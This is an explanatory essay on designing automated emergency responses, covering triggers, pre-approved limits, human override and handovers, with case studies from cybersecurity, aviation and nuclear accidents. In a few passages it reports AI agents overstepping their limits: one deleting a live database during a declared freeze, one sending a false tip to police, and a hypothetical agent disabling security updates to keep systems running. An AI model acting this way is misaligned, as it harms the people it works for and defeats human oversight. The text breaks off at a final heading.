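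These games used invented states, and the models were offered nuclear options and had nothing at stake. All three models are also out of date. Other results vary with the model and the set-up. In their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios and found that some, such as Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended escalation more readily than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter repeated an earlier war game with two simple changes that any user could make, and escalation fell substantially. They concluded that calls to restrict the models' military use were premature. But if small changes in the set-up make a model less likely to escalate, other small changes could make it more likely to, and a government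 can't see how its opponent has set up its models.

A more dependable precaution is to let scripts intercept attacks but require a person to decide whether to strike back. Destroying an incoming missile gives the other side no new reason to fire, but attacking the launcher does. The American exemption for automatic defence already roughly follows this rule, since it covers interception but not retaliation. Interception is still dangerous if the supposed missile is a crewed aircraft, as the Tornado was, so the two sides also need a quick way to tell each other about mistakes. Before the American and Chinese leaders met in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that they discuss an AI hotline and how to handle AI errors. AsiaNews (2026) reported that the summit produced no concrete announcements on AI.

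## Write the trigger and the action

After deciding that a machine may act without asking, people still have to write down when it acts and what it does. Suppose a company wants a script to respond to ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand money for the key. The script should cut an infected laptop off from the network before the encryption reaches shared files.

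### The parts of a script

The script needs a measurable signal and a threshold. Ransomware rewrites files much faster than people do, so the company could count the files a program rewrites each minute and act when the count passes 300. It would then lose about 300 files before the script responds. A lower threshold would save some of them but might cut off an employee converting a folder of photographs. The company can replay a few months of recorded activity to see how many honest users each threshold would have interrupted.

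A second signal can confirm the first. The company might plant decoy files that no employee has a reason to touch, and treat any change to them as a sign of attack. The firewall can detect a third signal, a surge of traffic from the laptop to the file server.

The action should be the smallest one that stops the harm. Here the script suspends the program that is rewriting files and blocks all the laptop's connections except one to the security team. The laptop stays switched on, because turning it off would erase evidence in its memory. The laptop reaches this safe state in seconds, whereas a chemical plant has to be shut down in a set order.

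The script also needs limits on its scope. For example, it might isolate only office laptops, and at most 20 an hour. Then if a faulty software update made every laptop look infected, most of the company could keep working. In a real outbreak, the twenty-first laptop would have to wait for a person, so the script should alert someone when it reaches the limit. Some actions also affect outsiders. Many customers of a mobile network can share one internet address, so blocking it cuts them all off. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* points out that automatic blocking or rerouting can affect other countries, where nobody agreed to the script.

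Both the employee and the security team need a notice that explains what happened and why. Without one, the employee may mistake the isolation for a fault and try to get around it by restarting the laptop or copying files to another machine.

Finally, the script needs a condition for ending the action. A block on an internet address can expire after an hour, because the script can block the address again if the attack continues. An isolated laptop should stay isolated until an analyst releases it, because reconnecting it automatically before anyone had looked at it would let the intruder back onto the network. An unanswered alert should go to the next person on the list.

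### Two signals out of three

Suppose that each of the three signals misses 5% of attacks and goes off in 2% of harmless bursts of activity, and that their errors are independent. The company has to choose how many signals must go off before the script acts.

| Signals needed | Attacks missed | Harmless bursts that trigger the script |
|---|---|---|
| The only one, if there is just one | 5% | 2% |
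| Any one of three | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| All three | 14.3% | Under 0.001% |

A script that requires two of the three signals misses an attack only if at least two fail to fire. The probability of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Compared with acting on any one of the three, this rule misses 58 times as many attacks but has a fiftieth as many false trips. It also has fewer misses and fewer false trips than a single signal, which helps to explain why engineers use it widely in industrial safety systems.

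The advantage depends on the signals failing independently. The file counter and the decoy files both rely on the security program on the laptop, so an intruder who disables that program disables both, and the firewall's signal alone is not enough to trigger the script. If intruders manage this in 10% of attacks, the script misses about 10.7% of all attacks instead of 0.7%, more than twice as many as a single signal that kept working. The company can reduce these misses by treating it as an alarm when the program stops reporting but the laptop is still sending traffic.

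A signal can also fail without anyone noticing. The script then runs only if both remaining signals trip, which raises the miss rate to 9.75%. If the company knows about the failure, it can let either remaining signal trigger the script until someone repairs the third, though about 4% of harmless bursts will then trigger it falsely.

### Actions approved in advance

Limits authorised in advance determine which actions a system may take immediately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes an arrangement for security software in which an accountable person defines a class of actions and the bounds on each. Actions inside the limits must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. They run at machine speed, but a supervisor can halt them and audits a sample afterwards. Actions outside the limits wait for approval, and the software cannot take any that are too urgent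 to wait. If only one of those actions could stop an emergency, the software will fail to stop it, so whoever sets the limits accepts some failures of this kind in advance.

Ghanem shows why reversibility matters with a 2025 incident in which an agent on a coding platform deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. A stored copy made it possible to recover the data. The platform's owner then separated development work from live data and made changes easier to undo.

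Under this scheme, a script may block a suspicious source at once if the block expires automatically. It may isolate a live server only if the organisation has tested an automatic way to restore it. Otherwise a person must approve the isolation. Changing the limits always requires a person.

One of Ghanem's rules is looser than this summary suggests, because it lets an urgent action run at once if it is either reversible or verifiable by an independent method. Read literally, the rule would let a script permanently delete data if the deletion had passed a test. A stricter version would require reversibility and treat verification as an extra safeguard. Ghanem reports no experiment and only hypothesizes that, when there are many actions, auditing a sample catches more errors than approving each one. Anthropic's test of permission requests showed how weak approving every action can be, but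 it didn't include a sample audit for comparison.

### Rating a defensive action

Britain's NCSC published a framework for rating such actions in September 2026. Dave Chismon explains in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that attackers' problems are largely technical. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, whereas defenders work on the live systems they are trying to protect. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's examples of mistakes, which are a repair that takes down remote access and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. Chismon added that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's systems and a botched defence that does the same.

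The framework rates an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table has a question for each heading and plausible answers for three actions.

| Question | Block an internet address for an hour | Isolate an office laptop | Isolate a hospital's patient-record server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: how many people does it affect? | Everyone who shares the address | One employee | Every ward |
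| Impact: what happens if it is a mistake? | Some customers cannot use the website | Someone loses a few hours' work | Staff treat patients without their records |
| Criticality: how essential is the system? | Usually low | Usually low | Very high |
| Predictability: are the side effects known? | Mostly | Yes | Often not, since other systems rely on it |
| Reversibility: can people undo it? | It ends automatically | Yes, in minutes | They can reconnect it, but cannot undo delayed treatment |

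A script can reasonably block the address and isolate the laptop at once. Ratings apply to individual machines, though, so a laptop that controls a laboratory's analysers should be rated more like the server. A person should decide whether to isolate the hospital server. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), the security researcher Florian Roth observes that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a live system offline can still take an hour. The hospital can shorten that delay by naming the decision-maker and agreeing the criteria beforehand. It can also script a hold that cuts the server's internet connection but leaves the wards connected.

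Protective action can itself be disruptive, as hospitals learned when the WannaCry worm struck in May 2017. Britain's National Audit Office counted 34 infected hospital and other health trusts in England and another 46 that were disrupted without being infected. Some of those 46 had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, though this may also have protected some of them from infection.

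All five headings describe the risk of acting, so a planner also needs to estimate the harm of doing nothing. For example, an intruder who encrypts the patient-record server would make it unavailable to the wards for much longer than isolating it would. The framework is therefore best for sorting actions, and the expected-loss calculation can then decide the close cases.

According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the lowest-risk tasks often involve advising a person rather than changing a system. Those tasks are the easiest to automate, but advice helps little when a person would respond too late. Chismon accepts that people still have no way to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low risk.

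### A safe state that was wrong

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

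Cruise commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car then followed its scripted response of getting out of traffic. A side camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not identify or track her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised some kind of collision had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

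Pulling over is often sensible, because a car stopped in a lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. San Francisco's fire department had complained that driverless taxis were getting in its way. The designers had chosen a safe state that suited most collisions and relied on the software to recognise the exceptions. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so that they would stay put after some crashes instead of pulling over.

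A car that has just hit something it cannot identify usually risks less by waiting a minute with its hazard lights on than by moving. Standing still is not always safe, for example on a railway crossing. In other systems too, when the evidence is unclear, the script should choose the state that does the least harm if the classification is wrong, and call a person.

### A threshold that people could see coming

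A trigger can also change the behaviour of the people it applies to. On January 4, 2016, China's stock exchanges began using market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

The index fell 5% on the first day. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in less than ten minutes. On January 7 the fall again reached 7%, this time within about two minutes of the restart, and the market closed about half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

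Economists call the likely cause a magnet effect. Investors who expect a halt sell early to avoid being trapped, and their selling brings the halt closer. In the mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and colleagues (2024), investors who have borrowed to buy shares cut their holdings as the threshold approaches, which makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely. Kin Ming Wong, Xiao Wei Kong and Min Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, found evidence of the effect in detailed trading data from China.

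The halts were not the only reason for the falls. Investors were also worried about the economy and the falling currency, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Two days of data cannot cleanly separate these causes. Still, when trading resumed after the 15-minute pause that was supposed to calm them, investors knew that another fall of two percentage points would lock them in until the next day.

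American exchanges also halt trading for 15 minutes, but at falls of 7% and 13%, and they close for the day only at 20%. In March 2020 the market triggered the 7% halt on four days and never reached 13%. The wider gap may have helped, although American investors were also used to the rule and the two crises were different.

Unlike stock exchanges, companies can usually keep their security thresholds secret, but intruders may find them by trial and error. An intruder who knows the limit is 300 files a minute can encrypt 299 a minute. At that speed, encrypting 100,000 files takes more than five and a half hours, so the rule still gives defenders more time. A second limit on the number of files rewritten per day would stop this slower attack as well.

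### Triggers for behaviour nobody foresaw

Writing a trigger seems to require knowing what can go wrong, and AI agents do unexpected things. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) make a related criticism of the European Union's AI Act in *Regulating AI Agents*. They argue that the law tacitly assumes people can draw clear bounds around a system when they put it into use and that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that both assumptions become unreliable for agents. Their main example is Anthropic's experiment in letting its model Claude run a vending machine. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, the agent lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

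A trigger can refer to measurable effects, such as money spent, files deleted or messages sent, regardless of the plan that produced them. Nobody would have thought to write a rule about live fish, but a program that paused the business once its losses reached $100 would still have limited the damage.

That works only when the harm shows up in the measurement. Claude sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in a single form, which would not exceed any sensible rate limit. For such cases, designers can list the few actions an agent may take and block everything else. An agent restricted to reading web pages could not have submitted the form. But the list has to stay current. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from four other countries warn that outdated lists can give agents access they should not have, and that attackers can exploit permissions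 checked only when a system starts up.

An agent can do harm using only permitted actions. The guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid restarts. If the agent is allowed to both install and postpone updates, neither the list of permitted actions nor a limit on activity would stop it. Someone would have to foresee the problem and add a trigger for overdue updates. The agencies conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but many companies already use them for more than that.

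The objection is therefore strongest against scripts that list forbidden behaviour. It is weaker against limits on effects and permissions, because they leave fewer harms that someone has to foresee.

### Checking a rule and checking a model

A company could instead let an AI model read the alert and choose the response. Unlike the rule, the model could take into account a note that an employee is moving an archive that morning. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 flaws planted in software and 18 real ones that nobody had known about, according to Ghanem. They produced acceptable repairs for 68% of the planted flaws they found. A bad repair does no harm in a contest, but it could cause an outage on a live system. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures probably understate what they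 can do today.

People can check a rule more completely. Three signals that are either on or off have eight combinations, and an engineer can test them all in a few minutes. Mathematical proof can extend this kind of guarantee to much larger programs, but it only shows that a program meets its specification. A faultless program would still have dragged the pedestrian if its specification required the car to pull over after every side impact and the sensors reported one. Most of the effort in checking rules should therefore go into the list of situations, ideally with people who did not write the list looking for cases it leaves out.

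A model's owners can cheaply test it on thousands of alerts, but these are only a sample of what it might receive, and real attacks may not resemble them. Owners can also change details that should make no difference and check whether the model's answer changes. Ghanem cites a study in which researchers asked GPT-4 whether pieces of code were vulnerable. Trivial renaming changed its answer in about one in six cases, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the check works on any model. Owners should repeat it after every update because the new version may make different mistakes.

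A model can choose among a few pre-authorised actions while an ordinary program enforces limits on each one, such as taking no more than 20 laptops offline in an hour. The worst outcome then depends on the limits, which people can check completely, and the model's judgement affects how often the outcome is good.

Models can also help people write better rules before an emergency. According to ITPro, one research question Chismon raises is whether AI could examine a program and show exactly which network connections the program could ever make. An engineer with that list could block every other connection and know in advance that the block would not break the program.

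## Settle who has the final say

Even a carefully written script will sometimes fire when the person in charge thinks it shouldn't. Someone has to decide beforehand whether that person can override it, because there will be no time to argue during the event.

A reasonable start is to compare how often the script and the person are right. Suppose the script wrongly assesses 1% of events and the person 5%, and their errors are independent. Out of 10,000 events, they disagree on 590, and the script is right in 495 of those, or 84%. But if a failing sensor raises the script's error rate to 10%, the person is right in 68% of their disagreements. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the final say should go to whichever errs less under current conditions, which can change without anyone noticing.

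### Four arrangements

People can divide authority with a script in four main ways.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | When it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person must approve | Nothing happens | There is time, and a wrong action is worse than a late one | The person is late, absent, or approves without checking |
| The person may veto | The action starts when the veto period ends | The person can usually respond, but might be unable to | The veto period is too short, or the person cancels a correct action |
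| The person may override | The action continues | The action must start at once and people can reverse it | The person stops a correct action, or cannot stop a wrong one |
| The person is locked out | The action continues | People under pressure, or intruders, are likely to cancel it wrongly | The script is wrong and nobody can stop it |

In the infected laptop example, an analyst could be allowed to override the isolation, while isolating the hospital's patient-record server would need someone's approval. Neither an AI agent nor anyone who only supervises it should be able to lift the limit on how many files it may delete, because a supervisor who can lift the limit during an emergency can be tricked into doing so.

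Airbus airliners since the A320 have used a lock-out. Their computers normally stop the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or raising the nose far enough to stall, however far the pilot moves the stick. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent false readings of the angle at which the wings met the air, and the computers twice pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on his stick, at first without effect. At least 110 passengers were injured. The aircraft had three such units, but Australian investigators found a flaw in how the software compared their readings.

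Different people can also hold the power to start an action and the power to stop it. Any rider may stop an escalator, but only staff should restart it. This division works well when everyone agrees which state is safe.

### Two orders at once

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, advises a manoeuvre and leaves the pilots to fly it. If two equipped aircraft are about to come too close, their computers coordinate by radio so that they advise one crew to climb and the other to descend.

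On the night of July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years, and maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alarm and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call him. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the accident.

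| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear a first warning of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly, and the instructor in command orders the descent |
| 36 | An advisory to climb sounds in the Tupolev and an advisory to descend in the Boeing. Both aircraft descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advisory to climb. The instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down |
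| 29 | The controller repeats his order, then gives the wrong position for the other aircraft |
| 22 | The Boeing's crew get an advisory to descend faster, and follow it |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio. The controller, busy with a third aircraft, does not hear them |
| 8 | The Tupolev's crew get an advisory to climb faster, which the copilot repeats aloud |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

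Either source of instructions alone would have prevented the collision. Simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their automatic advisories. The controller's order came too late to keep the required distance, but the BFU concluded that it would have prevented the collision if the automatic system had not reacted.

The instructor had reasons to obey the controller. The controller had given his urgent order seven seconds before the advisory, and the crew had already begun to act on it. Their flight manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and the advisory as a recommendation, although another passage prohibited manoeuvring against an advisory. The crew had studied the system in a classroom but had never practised with it in a simulator. The controller could not have corrected his order, because he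 could not see the advisories on his screen.

The instructor may not have realised that the other crew would get the opposite advisory. A pilot who ignores the system gives up their own aircraft's protection, and the harm is greater when the other aircraft also has the system. The training guidelines attached to ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter from the United Nations' aviation agency to its member states, explain that a crew that does not respond also limits the manoeuvres available to the other aircraft's system. The other aircraft is then worse off than if the first had not carried the system. The same would be true if two warehouse robots coordinated to pass each other on the left and a supervisor steered one of them to the right.

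### Changing the rule, the software and the pilot's task

Seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, two wide-bodied jets nearly collided over Japan in much the same way. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) recounts that a controller's instructions conflicted with an ACAS advisory and a crew manoeuvred against the advisory. Japanese investigators published their report on July 12, 2002, eleven days after Überlingen.

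ICAO's amended *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* settled the conflict in 2003. Pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The text still preserves the pilot's "best judgement and full authority". The BFU had criticised that wording in the earlier rules because a pilot who gets an advisory has no better basis for a decision than the system does. However, some exception is sensible because a pilot may have information that the system lacks, such as that the aircraft is close to stalling.

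Engineers also changed the software to cope with a pilot who disobeys. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a guide from the European air traffic organisation, explains that the older version would not reverse its advisories while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude, so the Boeing's crew kept getting advisories to descend while the Tupolev was also descending. Engineers had developed a correction before the accident, and a simulation showed that it would have reversed the advisories in time, provided the Boeing's crew had reacted. Lincoln Laboratory (2018) evaluated the new version on more than eight million simulated encounters, including some in which one pilot ignores the advisory. According to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, the new version became mandatory in Europe only in December 2015, more than thirteen years after the collision.

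The clearer rule did not make pilots obey reliably. IFALPA and IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by the international federations of pilots and controllers, cites a EUROCONTROL study of a year of radar data from the core of European airspace. Crews followed only 38% of advisories correctly, and in 34% of cases they manoeuvred in the opposite direction. A later edition of the study, Michalski and Drozdowski's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), also reported that some aircraft fly every day with the system out of service or set only to give warnings. Radar data don't show why pilots acted as they did, so some may have had good reasons. The rule gives the script the final say, but the pilot still controls the aircraft.

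Airbus responded by connecting the advisories to the autopilot, which flies the manoeuvre without waiting for the crew's approval, while the crew watch and can take over at any time. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 aircraft and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of advisories. Advisories are rare, so the percentage may be based on few events, and leaving the autopilot on does not prove that anyone checked it. The pilots' federation IFALPA had set conditions for such systems in *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2014), including a warning before any automatic change of path and the ability to disconnect the autopilot before or during the manoeuvre.

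### Too easy to override, or too hard

At Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, people overrode an automated response that was correct. Early on March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam. The valve should have closed seconds later, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started emergency pumps that injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute.

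The operators did not know that water was escaping. A light on the panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and they took this to mean that it had closed. Their gauge also showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system. A rising level normally means the system has plenty of water, but steam forming elsewhere was pushing water up into the tank while the system emptied. Their training had stressed that the tank must not fill completely. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, an operator shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

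Nobody closed off the leak for more than two hours, and about half the reactor core melted. The presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It also found that the same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators had cut back the pumps too. That reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the leak in about twenty minutes. As with the near miss over Japan, the warning from that incident had not reached the people who needed it.

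Within weeks of the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission instructed plants of this design to keep the pumps running until certain conditions were met, such as the cooling water staying at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point for twenty minutes. Operators could still stop the pumps, but they first had to check a measurement that showed whether the reactor needed them.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the automatic action was wrong and crews could not counter it in time. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. A faulty sensor reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

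Pilots could stop MCAS with a switch on the control column, but it started again five seconds after they released the switch. The Lion Air captain countered it more than twenty times before handing the controls to his first officer, who was less effective. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew had to diagnose a system they did not know existed while the same sensor was causing other false warnings. The day before, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft. They had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and they cut power to the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely.

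The Ethiopian crew had learned about MCAS after the first crash and also cut the power. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail made the hand wheel, their remaining way to correct it, too hard to turn. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. A congressional investigation found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic.

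The US aviation regulator required changes before the aircraft could fly again. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree too much. It activates only once for each event, and its strength is limited so that a pilot can always counter it by pulling back on the control column.

### Acting only when the person does not

The automatic ground-collision system on the F-16 fighter, which Inagaki rated as level 6, avoids most disagreements because it takes over only if the pilot does not react to its warning. The US Air Force began installing it in 2014. It continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. Just before recovery becomes impossible, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The pilot can cancel the recovery.

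Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The engineers who built the automatic system for preventing crashes into the ground therefore put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The computer waits so long to act that an alert pilot will nearly always have pulled up already. In 2016, the Air Force released a recording of a student who passed out in a hard turn. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, and the computer pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

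By the early 2020s, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credited the system with saving at least ten aircraft and their pilots. Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, and that judgement is fairly secure because a computer can use recorded flight data to project the path of a diving aircraft with an unresponsive pilot. Before the system, crashes into the ground had caused about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

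On December 20, 2025, a different kind of aircraft landed automatically in an emergency for the first time. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing after takeoff from Aspen, Colorado. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands after Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the operator's account that the pilots put on their oxygen masks and Garmin's emergency systems engaged automatically. The software chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed the aircraft there.

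Neither pilot was incapacitated. They decided to leave the system in control, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, and the operator called this "conservative judgment". The pilots had just lost cabin pressure and had reason to doubt their own fitness, since lack of oxygen impairs judgement before people notice it. They could also watch the system and take over if it went wrong.

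According to King Air Magazine, however, the system automatically radioed "pilot incapacitation". The trigger had correctly detected the pressure loss, but the message misled air traffic controllers about the crew's condition. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes the Federal Aviation Administration as saying the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control, so the crew may have been unable to correct the message. At Überlingen, a controller's wrong idea of what a crew was doing helped cause the collision. The false message did no harm here, but a system that announces who is in control should report only what it has detected.

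### A rule, and where it breaks down

These cases differ in the quality of the script's signal, what the person could see, and how hard it was to override the action.

| Case | Script's signal | What the person could see | Effort of overriding | Who was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen, Tupolev | Good | Little in the dark, and a controller's order to descend | None, since the pilots flew the manoeuvre | Script |
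| Three Mile Island | Good | A misleading gauge and light | Slight | Script |
| 737 MAX | One faulty sensor | Conflicting warnings and a nose that kept dropping | Great, and repeated | Crew |
| F-16, unconscious pilot | Good | Nothing | Slight, but impossible for this pilot | Script |
| King Air | Good on pressure, wrong about the crew | The whole landing | Slight | No dispute |

They support the following rule for assigning the final say.

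1. If waiting does little harm, require a person's approval.
2. If the script has to act sooner and coordinates with someone else's script, give it the final say. A person may decline to follow it when following would be dangerous, but must not do the opposite.
3. If it acts alone on several independent signals, let it start at once, and let people stop it after checking a stated condition.
4. If it relies on one signal, limit its action to something a person can easily counter, and do not let it repeat the action after someone has cancelled it.
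5. If the person may be unconscious or absent, let the script act when the person does not, and return control as soon as the person takes it.

An AI model's assessment of an emergency should count as one signal, however much data the model has processed, unless something independent of the model confirms it. The fourth point therefore covers AI systems that shut down equipment based on their own assessment.

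Making the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island harder to stop would have protected the reactor, while making MCAS harder to stop on the 737 MAX would have left the pilots with even less chance of recovering. The rule separates the two cases by the quality of the signal, so it depends on designers judging that quality correctly. Boeing's engineers and the regulator both misjudged the danger of relying on one sensor. Designers who are unsure should treat the signal as weak and accept that people will sometimes cancel a correct action.

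The fifth point conflicts with Überlingen and Three Mile Island in another way. The F-16 system leaves control with an active pilot, but the Tupolev's crew and the reactor operators were also active, and they were wrong. The rule works for the F-16 because almost no conscious pilot means to hit the ground, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. At Three Mile Island, adding water and holding it back each seemed protective to somebody. When the right response is open to dispute, a person's activity is not enough evidence that they understand the problem.

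## Design the handover

If a system acts only when a person doesn't, it has to return control once the person responds. Other systems hand control to a person when they meet conditions they cannot handle. These handovers tend to come at a bad moment, because the same conditions are often hard for people too.

A complete handover has five steps. The table shows each step for a car driving itself along a motorway towards roadworks and for an AI agent moving a company's customer records to a new database.

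| Step | Car | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The system recognises its limit | The lane markings end ahead | Some records have a format it cannot convert |
| It warns the person | A chime, then a vibrating seat | A message to the engineer on call, then a phone call |
| It keeps control while the person works out what is happening | Keeps steering and slows down | Finishes the current batch and starts no more |
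| It confirms that the person has taken over | Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road | The engineer accepts the task and names the records to convert by hand |
| It falls back to a safe state if nobody has | Stops with its hazard lights on | Leaves the old database in service |

Automation that simply switches itself off skips the third step and leaves control with someone who may not yet know there is a problem.

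### Taking the wheel and understanding the road

A driver can grab the steering wheel in a second or two, because the movement is familiar and requires no knowledge of the traffic. Deciding whether to brake or change lanes takes longer. The driver has to find out where the other cars are, how fast they are moving and why the system handed over control, and can look in only one direction at a time.

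*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing something that kept their eyes busy. A smaller review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, also found that alerts reduced takeover time, by about 65%.

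The average takeover time does not show the much slower drivers who account for the collisions, as Martens and Zhang (2020) pointed out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. Drivers also take over faster when they have less time. In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally drove worse. In a 2017 study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took over without any emergency and took about 2 to 26 seconds to do so.

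Drivers can have their hands back on the wheel before they are driving well. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds after a handover to steer steadily again. In a 2016 experiment by Kathrin Zeeb and colleagues, drivers who had been reading or watching a video got their hands back on the wheel as quickly as the others but drifted further from the centre of the lane. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018), based on 753 simulated takeovers, found that performance depended strongly on the time available, traffic density and previous practice.

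Vinayak Dixit and colleagues (2016) studied reports filed in California by companies testing self-driving cars on real roads. When the automation disengaged, the test drivers took control in 0.83 seconds on average. They were professionals paid to watch for this, so the figure shows how fast an alert person can take the wheel. Even they reacted more slowly as the cars covered more miles, which Dixit and colleagues attributed to growing trust.

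### Drivers who saw the object and hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo tested what happens when the automation gives no warning. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a car that steered and kept its distance by itself. After 30 minutes of faultless driving, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not react. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it. With so few drivers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%.

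The car's reminders to supervise kept inattentive drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes. The drivers could see the object but did not understand that they had to act, apparently because half an hour of good driving by the car had led them to expect it to deal with the object.

*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used data from 54 of the participants to look for earlier signs of trouble. Drivers who later crashed tended to look at the road less, to stare narrowly at its centre when they did look, and to respond slowly to reminders. An algorithm that combined the three signs identified most of these drivers, but it still needs to be validated on drivers whose data were not used to build it.

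In related tests, no driver crashed when the automated car asked them to take over before they reached a similar object. An explicit request makes clear who has to act, but the system can make one only if it detects that it has reached its limit. When it fails without detecting the failure, the other four steps never begin. Designers therefore need to find out how often this happens and cannot assume that a person watching will compensate. They can add an independent check, such as a separate emergency brake with its own sensor.

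### Ten seconds and a fallback

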